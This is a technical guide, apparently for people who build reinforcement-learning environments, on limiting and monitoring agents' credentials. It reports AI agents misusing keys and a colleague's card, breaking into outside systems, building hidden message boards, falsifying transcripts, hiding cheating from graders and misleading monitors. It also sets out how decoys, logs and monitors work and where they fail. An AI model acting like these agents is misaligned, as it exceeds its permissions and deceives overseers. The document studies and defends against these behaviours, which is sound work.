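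The two replays gave different results on whether a plain statement of fact is enough to stop Mythos 5. One possible reason is where the statement appeared. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, while the Institute's edits were in a long summary of past work. Anthropic found a similar effect with a reminder to stay within the task's scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed.

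### What the incidents can and can't show about fake credentials

These incidents show that a model can correctly describe the harm in an action and take it anyway, and that it can keep believing it is in a simulation despite a good deal of contrary evidence. But they all happened in evaluations where the agents had orders to break into something and their usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and none of the researchers compared a model trained with fake credentials to one trained without them. The incidents therefore can't show that dummy keys caused the behaviour, or how often a refund agent would do anything similar.

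Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of that belief. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was fake. At that rate, the refund run would contain about 80 such episodes. Most of the episodes Anthropic found were in a subset of computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. Agents guessed large numbers of passwords, reset the passwords of other accounts and bypassed logins. One agent was asked to buy a ticket. It had no credit card of its own but could see a colleague's. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse and then used it, because this was "a sandbox anyway".

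The model was right that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. But within the affected kinds of task, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, so training was not strengthening the habit overall. Anthropic found no single root cause.

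More realistic mocks can't solve this alone. An agent that correctly decides a payments service is fake shouldn't conclude that it may use any key it finds there. Builders should aim for an agent that treats credentials the same way whether or not it thinks the service is real. Instructions can also help. Anthropic now advises evaluators to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), since a claim may turn out to be false. For the refund task, "Use only the three credentials issued for this ticket" is better than "This is a test system".

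Instructions can have a large effect. When OpenAI ran its models on the same kind of cybersecurity evaluation with the prompt and surrounding software from its products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But Anthropic's reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, and a rollout of a refund task may last ten, so the reward has to support the same rule as the instructions.

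### Training a small model to use less authority

Tu and Tu tested whether reinforcement learning could teach that restraint directly. Their measure of excess authority, described earlier, compares the most authority an agent used or attempted to use with the limit set for the task. They built this measure into the reward and trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks involving a command line and simulated services. The tasks included reading files, fixing code, recovering from errors and asking a person for help. More than a third tested whether the model resisted temptations, such as secrets left as lures.

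The model attempted each task eight times, with at most 20 tool calls per attempt. A broker outside the sandbox examined each proposed action, ran it if the rules allowed, and then checked what had actually changed. Programs, not a judge model, computed the score by multiplying each of eight measurements by a fixed weight and adding the results:

| Measurement | What it captures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
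| $S$ | Success at the task | +0.60 |
| $E$ | Enough evidence for the answer | +0.20 |
| $H$ | A justified request for human help | +0.10 |
| $B$ | Severity of any action that the broker had to block | −0.75 |
| $P$ | Excess authority | −0.20 |
| $F_r$ | Reads of forbidden material | −0.12 |
| $U$ | Long or repetitive work | −0.05 |
| $F_u$ | Malformed calls | −0.05 |

A clean solution with good evidence scores 0.80. If the agent also attempts something severe enough to set $B$ to 1, the score falls to at most 0.05, even though the block prevented any harm.

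Tu and Tu then tested the model on 500 new tasks, for a total of 2,896 attempts. Their main measure, safe success, requires the agent to complete the task with enough evidence, make only the permitted changes and use no excess authority. The task completion rates before training are derived from the other two rows.

| Share of attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 68.92% | 99.27% |
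| Completed it safely | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Completed it with excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |

About nine tenths of the 34-point gain in safe success came from completing more tasks, but restraint also improved. Among completed attempts, the share with excess authority fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. The model became safer while completing more tasks, even though the easiest way to improve a score for restraint is to do less.

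Of the 500 test tasks, 200 belonged to families left out of training. On these, the trained model completed all 1,020 attempts safely, compared with 689 for the original model. The original model pursued the planted lures 79 times and attempted 52 forbidden reads, while the trained model did neither.

These results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, that run reached 97.63% safe success, while the other two reached about 86%, partly because they sent malformed requests to unfamiliar services. All three beat the original model's 61.65%. The best run made 98% of its gain in the first third of training, which Tu and Tu take as a sign that their tasks were too alike.

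A harder test came from ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark of 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool is enough but may fail briefly.

| Model | Chose excess privilege, ordinary prompt | With an instruction about privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 more tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

The first 1,500 tasks had made no difference with the ordinary prompt. Half of the 400 additional tasks imitated the benchmark's style without copying its scenarios, so the later improvement is stronger evidence that the method can be extended than that the restraint spreads by itself. The model had apparently learned how to limit its authority in settings like those it trained in, but elsewhere it did so mainly when asked.

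Tu and Tu tested only one small model on synthetic tasks, and they set the weights in the formula by hand without trying alternatives. They recommend this training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes. If the trained model's 0.79% rate applied to the refund run, about 2,500 rollouts would still involve excess authority.

### Scoring the path as well as the result

Tu and Tu's formula has a weakness that matters on hard tasks. An agent that completes a task after a forbidden read, with $P$ equal to 1, scores 0.48. One that gathers good evidence but honestly fails scores 0.20. Suppose one of eight attempts is of the first kind and the other seven are of the second. The average is then 0.235, and the overreaching attempt beats it by about 0.25, so the update encourages it. (Tu and Tu used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

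The remedy is to score success through credential misuse below an honest failure. For example, in a group of 16 refund rollouts, four agents might issue the refund properly, two might issue it with a key that doesn't belong to them, and ten might fail without misusing anything. The table shows the advantage that ordinary GRPO gives each of these three outcomes under three ways of scoring.

| Rollout | Only the result counts | Misuse scores 0 | Misuse scores −1 |
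|---|---|---|---|
| Proper refund | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.46 |
| Refund with another key | +1.29 | −0.58 | −1.88 |
| Honest failure | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

A score of 0 for misuse looks strict, but it gives an agent that is about to fail no reason to hold back. If the agent is caught it loses nothing, and if the checker misses the misuse it gets full marks. More generally, let misuse score $-k$ when the checker catches it and 1 when the checker misses it, with a probability $m$ of missing it. For an agent that would otherwise score 0, misuse pays when

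$$m - (1-m)k > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k=0$, any gap in the checker is enough. With $k=1$, the checker would have to miss more than half of all misuse.

A penalty like this can make agents timid if the checker flags innocent work. For example, an agent that succeeds in 25% of its attempts does better on average by not trying at all if the checker wrongly gives −1 to more than one attempt in five. The penalty should therefore cover only acts that have no innocent explanation, such as sending a request with a credential that belongs to someone else. An agent that tries to read the shipping records with its own database role and gets an error has done nothing wrong. It should lose marks only if it then bypasses the refusal.

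Agents might also learn to misuse keys only where the checker can't detect it. OpenAI found that some models tried to hide cheating from automated graders by erasing or altering their outputs. It also observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors used. The builder should score misuse from the mock's log, which is kept outside the sandbox and records the key used in each request.

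The agent's stated reasons are a poor basis for the score. In the Python package run, Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed in its reasoning that everything was simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on a model's reasoning, because that might teach the model to hide its thinking. Asking the agent whether it understands the rules is no better, since six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

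### Rewarding a request for access or an honest stop

The spreadsheet agent at OpenAI could earn a reward only by using files it couldn't access. The best fix for an accidentally impossible task like this is to repair it, but some tasks should be impossible on purpose so that agents learn what to do when they lack access.

Anthropic makes some tasks that teach boundaries by adding a legitimate obstacle to an ordinary task and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. To measure the effect of a wider range of boundary tasks, it compared the released Mythos 5 with a model trained on the wider range from the same halfway point. A grading model rated how far each one bent the evidence to justify its preferred action, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the halfway point. It fell to 2.8 in the model trained on the wider range and to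 4.1 in Mythos 5.

Anthropic had worried about timidity too. While training Mythos 5, it made one version of the model with early forms of these tasks and one without. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and doubts that they were particularly to blame for any laziness. The comparison was also confounded because the released version was trained with a penalty for unnecessary questions, which could explain some of its appeal.

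A builder can keep an agent from learning to give up too readily by limiting the share of impossible tasks. If a share $q$ of the refund tasks is impossible, an agent that always stops succeeds in $q$ of them, while one that always attempts the refund succeeds in 25% of the rest. Always stopping succeeds more often once $q$ exceeds 20%. GRPO's scaling within each group changes the exact threshold, but making 5% of the tasks impossible, or 1,000 tasks, would leave a comfortable margin. Stopping on a solvable task should earn no more than any other honest failure. If it earned 0.3, the agent would do best to give up whenever it thought its chance of success was below 30%.

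The agent also needs a working way to stop. In one of Anthropic's replays, researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. In the original run, without that option, it had broken into another company's system. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had a command for giving up, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times over the rest of the run. It also found a password in a file on an outside organisation's machine and used it to gain administrator access.

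In the refund tasks suggested earlier, where the payments key is read-only, the builder could add a tool for requesting access. The agent would state which permission it lacks and why it needs it. A program would grant some requests and refuse others. The agent would have to finish the refund if it got access, and otherwise report the problem and stop. A small deduction from the reward for unnecessary requests would discourage the agent from asking every time.

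A less obvious risk is that agents learn to treat a broken tool as a sign that their honesty is being tested. If every failure in training is permanent, they can succeed by stopping at the first error, without learning to respect limits. Some failures should therefore clear up on a second try, and some should have a permitted alternative. Tu and Tu's 400 extra tasks included both brief failures and tempting shortcuts. The model learned to resist the shortcuts without giving up sooner. In tests, safe success rose from 121 to 142 of 152 attempts on tasks with brief failures, and from 8 to 64 of 64 on tasks with shortcuts.

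### Penalising the use of planted keys

A builder can test restraint more directly by leaving a key that the task doesn't need, such as an administrator's payments key in an old configuration file. The key should work on the mock service. If the service rejected it with a 401 error, the agent would learn that stray keys are useless, which is often false in a real company, and wouldn't need to learn that they are off limits.

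The penalty should apply when the agent sends the key in a request, not when it opens the file containing the key. An agent looking for the refund policy may come across the key by chance, and punishing it for that would teach it not to read files. The penalty also shouldn't depend on whether the request succeeded.

A timid agent would refuse keys that it is supposed to use. Many legitimate tasks involve fetching a password from a file or password manager as instructed. The builder should include such tasks, with the same kind of key in the same kind of place as in the traps, so that the only difference is whether someone has authorised its use. This also makes it harder for the agent to recognise a trap by its appearance. If every key in an old configuration file were a trap, the agent could get full marks by avoiding keys in those files, without learning to check whether it was authorised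 to use them.

Even so, an agent that doesn't misuse planted keys may be behaving well partly because it suspects a test, and it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models they replayed, but they think part of the improvement over earlier models may come from its greater awareness that it might be under evaluation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

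Numbers alone can't rule this out. Tu and Tu's trained model took none of the lures in 1,020 attempts on unfamiliar kinds of task. By the rule of three, its true rate could be almost 0.3%, which would be about 940 rollouts in the refund run. All of those attempts also used the same broker and conventions as the training.

A better check compares planted temptations with accidental ones. The builder can test the agent on services and styles of key that were kept out of training, and on tasks where the temptation is something left within reach during ordinary work, like the colleague's credit card in Anthropic's ticket task. If the agent leaves the planted administrator key alone but pays with the colleague's card, it has learned to recognise planted keys, and the builder should add more varied tasks before relying on the score.

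## Testing credentials before a run and watching their use

Even well-trained agents sometimes overreach, so the limits on their credentials have to work. A scope can look right on a settings page and still allow a call that the builder meant to block. The builder should therefore test each limit before the run and log how agents use their credentials during it.

### Tests before the run

Testing a permitted call first shows whether the payments key works at all. If it doesn't, the service will refuse every forbidden call too, and a builder who tested only those calls would think the scope was working.

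| Test | What to try in the refund task | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The task is solvable | A script refunds the duplicate and closes the ticket with exactly the three issued credentials | The checker gives full marks |
| 2. Forbidden calls fail | A payout, a third refund, a database write, a ticket in another project | The service refuses each for the expected reason, and no record changes |
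| 3. The key fails elsewhere and afterwards | The same refund request from a machine outside the sandbox, then from inside after expiry | Every attempt fails |
| 4. Rollouts are separate | Two rollouts search for each other's customers, tickets and messages | Neither finds anything |
| 5. No real secrets | A scan of the container image, files, database and instructions | The only keys it finds are dummies or placeholders |
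| 6. The prompt is accurate | A probe inside the sandbox tries everything the prompt allows or rules out | Every result matches the prompt |

A reference solution follows only one path through the task. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reference solutions don't always cover the routes an agent may find, and they can hide faults in the environment. The model's developers therefore built an adversarial agent that tried to get a full score with a wrong or incomplete solution, and they dropped every task it succeeded on. In the refund task, such an agent might close the ticket without paying anyone. The checker should also fail the untouched starting state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Endless Terminals, a project that keeps a task only after validating its tests for both the starting state and the finished task.

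The first test is worth running on all 20,000 tasks, which takes four hours at 5,000 rollouts an hour. If the builder checked only 300 tasks and all of them passed, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the full set could still be broken. That is 200 tasks, or 3,200 rollouts in which agents would face an unintended obstacle.

An ordinary bearer token fails the third test because it works for whoever holds it. To pass that test, the mock or relay must accept each key only from its own rollout's network connection. The builder should also leave a database session open past the expiry time to check whether it still works, since some databases check a password only at login.

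The fourth test works better if one rollout leaves a random word everywhere it can, including in the names of things it requests, and the other looks for that word. Searching for the other rollout's customer isn't enough, because agents can also pass messages through a service they share. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the message board that OpenAI's agents rebuilt in July. They found that agents could post to it with only the permissions needed to install packages, because the package service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

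The scanner in the fifth test also needs testing. The builder can plant a string that looks like a key but isn't on the list of dummies, and confirm that the scanner reports it.

The sixth test would have caught the mismatch behind the Anthropic incidents, where the prompt ruled out internet access but the sandbox had it. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to check that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision. The opposite mismatch matters too, because the task is impossible if the prompt lists a ticket system that the refund agent can't reach.

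Someone other than the task's builder should also test it. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), one AI agent builds each environment and another audits it. The auditor is told to distrust the builder's comments and claims and to rely on evidence such as database states and log files. For the refund task, an auditor would confirm that payouts are blocked by finding a 403 in the service's own log, rather than by trusting the builder's notes.

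Settings can also change during a 64-hour run. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) compares the year's incidents and concludes that developers must verify boundaries while agents are operating. Repeating the second, third, fourth and sixth tests every hour would add very little to a run of 320,000 rollouts.

### What to log for each call

The mock or relay should write one log entry for every call, including refused ones. Each entry should record the time, rollout, task, action, resource and result. It should identify the key by a fingerprint, so that the log doesn't become another place to steal keys from. It should also record which update of the model was running, because some problems appear only as a trend over training.

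At ten calls per rollout, the refund run would produce 3.2 million log entries. If each takes 500 bytes, the log would be 1.6 gigabytes, small enough to keep in full.

The log must be kept where the agent cannot alter it. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident and found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. In these cases, the command that ran was not the one the agent appeared to run. OpenAI found that no tampering had affected the logs its graders and monitors used. Both findings may be right, since a log can accurately record the agent's request and still be wrong about what the sandbox did with it. The payments service's log avoids this problem because it records the refund itself.

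A log is also much less useful if part of it is missing. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material for outside investigators, and the fourth incident, from January, was among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no other case as serious. A builder can catch this kind of gap early by comparing the number of rollouts in the log with the number the platform started, and by checking that every issued key matches a known rollout.

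### Patterns that deserve an alert

A single refused call is normal, but a rising rate of refused calls may mean that training is rewarding agents for probing the limits of their access. OpenAI found such a rise in out-of-bounds probing only when it reviewed old training runs.

Suppose that at the start of a run, 2% of refund rollouts include a refused call, and by the end 4% do. The hourly count of these rollouts rises from 100 to 200, but by fewer than two each hour. An alert that compares each hour with the previous one would miss the increase, so it should compare each hour with the first few hours of the run. The builder should also count refused payouts separately from refused reads, since no honest solution needs a payout.

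Any use of a key after its rollout ends should trigger an immediate alert. The likely causes are a leaked key, a sandbox that didn't shut down or a late retry by the relay. A grace period of a few seconds removes most late retries. If the call succeeded, revocation has also failed.

A key that appears in several rollouts is just as serious. It may mean that agents are sharing credentials, or that the platform copied a sandbox after adding the key. Even if the cause is only a bug, the key's caps no longer limit the damage one rollout can do.

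An unknown key may just be a typing error, such as a dropped character, which a program can recognise by comparing the string with the agent's own key. A complete key that the run never issued is more worrying. Raftari recounts a May 2026 evaluation in which Google's Gemini had unintended internet access and got into three real organisations' systems. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time, but by then it had access. A broker that inspects outgoing requests could refuse any login with a credential the run didn't issue and raise an alert before the agent gets in.

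### Decoy keys as alarms

A decoy key is a planted credential that no task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. The idea is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising it and lists his four kinds of decoy: fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn an improper commission by sending loan applicants to an outside lender. When 20% of the applications on the list were fake, the researchers detected every improper referral.

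Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on AI agents that were trying to export protected records from a mock service. In a first trial, a small model ignored the decoys because it found a real key on a debugging page, and it had the records within six calls. In the main experiment, another small model made 20 attempts under each of three conditions:

| Debugging page | Records exported | Agent detected and cut off |
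|---|---|---|
| Showed the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Showed a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key accounted for all of the prevention, and the decoy only added detection. The experiment used one service and told the agent where to look, so the detection rate may be much lower elsewhere. But the first trial suggests that a decoy should be placed where an agent would naturally look for a key, and that it doesn't protect a real key left nearby.

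Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In a later trial, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key in its instructions, but it still opened the debugging page, used the decoy it found there and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the decoy but did not use it. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

False alarms also take up people's time. If 0.1% of refund rollouts used a decoy by mistake, the run would produce 320 alerts, or five an hour. A program should handle single alerts and call a person when several rollouts of one task set off the alarm, or when the rate rises. Giving each rollout its own decoy shows which rollout caused each alert. The builder should exclude decoys from routine secret scans, which might otherwise test whether the keys work.

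A decoy key normally raises an alarm only when someone uses it, so an agent could copy one into a message unnoticed. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that watches for this. The software that runs the agent's tools holds the real credentials, and the model's context contains only decoys, so a decoy in the model's text is a sign of a leak. The prototype doesn't check credentials inside tool calls, where a refund agent would normally send them, so the service has to check those.

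### Keeping alarms out of the reward

Lowering an agent's score whenever an alarm goes off can teach the agent to cheat without setting off the alarm. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this kind of penalty with monitors that looked for cheating on coding tasks. In most runs, the agent still learned to cheat in ways the monitors missed. For example, agents more often added explanations that made the cheating look innocent. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better at similar or lower accuracy, because the agent had no pattern to exploit.

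An exact record of which key the agent sent makes such tricks difficult, so the builder can still penalise use of the planted keys described in the previous section. But agents may learn to recognise those keys, so the alarm keys should be different, and their alerts should never affect the score. The builder can then use the alarm keys to check whether the agent also avoids keys it wasn't trained to avoid.

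An alarm key should open something useless for the task, such as a fake payroll system, so that using it gains the agent nothing. If the key helped the agent pay the customer, the agent would be rewarded for misusing it unless its score were adjusted.

### What to do when an alert is real

The builder should agree on the response before the run, including who may stop it.

1. Stop the affected tasks. Pause their sandboxes without deleting them, and pause the whole run if the cause is unclear.
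2. Revoke the keys involved, along with any that agents created, and try each one to confirm that it no longer works.
3. Preserve the logs, transcripts, sandbox snapshots and the service's own storage before anyone cleans up.
4. Search the logs for everything the keys changed, and undo what can be undone. On a mock back end this may be nothing. On a test tenant it could include emails, webhooks and new accounts.
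5. Notify the service's provider and anyone the agents affected, even if the investigation isn't finished.
6. Remove tainted rollouts from training, and restore an earlier version of the model if it has already learned from them.

Notification matters because victims may not know that anything happened. Within four days of starting its first review, Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations, and the two it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

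Removing only the rollouts that set off an alarm can make training worse. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts in a group succeed by misusing a key and the other 12 fail honestly. Each misuse has an advantage of +1.73. If the alarm catches three and the system drops them, the fourth becomes the only success among 13, and its advantage rises to

$$A = \frac{1 - 1/13}{\sqrt{(1/13)(12/13)}} \approx +3.46$$

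The update now reinforces the undetected misuse twice as strongly. It's safer to discard the whole group and keep the task out of the run until someone fixes the cause.

Deleting rollouts does not change the model if updates have already used them. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic then resumed training from a version saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments responsible. If a refund run saves the model every hour, going back to the last save before the misuse would lose little more than the training done since the misuse began.

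### OpenAI's detection record

The 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how much depends on the decision to stop. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence for the following two months:

| Date | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security alert led them to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
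| July 5 | After an outage, they found an unauthorised user and altered settings on the package service | Took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | No new finding | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations on a rebuilt service |
| July 19 | A security alert showed unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
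| July 20 | They found Hugging Face credentials in preserved files | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |
| July 25 | The investigation was continuing | Stopped all training and use of the research model chiefly responsible |

Responders traced the June 27 alert to the right evaluation and recognised the message board, but the agents kept their credentials for another eight days, long enough for three complete refund runs. OpenAI acknowledges that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' communication. Journalists Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count the late-May sighting among several missed chances.

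The agents had stored files in an outside account. OpenAI removed the files from public view but preserved them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in these files during its own response, so both companies could see that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI would have lost that evidence if it had deleted the files.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also adding decoy-based alarms, automated tests of its controls and a tool that can stop every evaluation of a given type. It is working on a way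 to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page.

OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its searches for this behaviour when it already knew what had happened. An agent's reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it, as it did with Anthropic's monitor in the Python package case.

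The pause rule addresses the June failure more directly. The alert was accurate, so nobody could have shown it to be false, and the rule would have called for a pause. The rule also helps with a problem Anthropic found in its own training, where reviewers wrongly dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms and left them in use. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

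If it took half an hour to notify someone and another half hour for them to decide, 5,000 more refund rollouts would still start in that time. The two clearest signals are a successful call after a rollout has ended and the same key appearing in several rollouts. For either one, a program should pause the affected tasks immediately and let a person decide when to resume.
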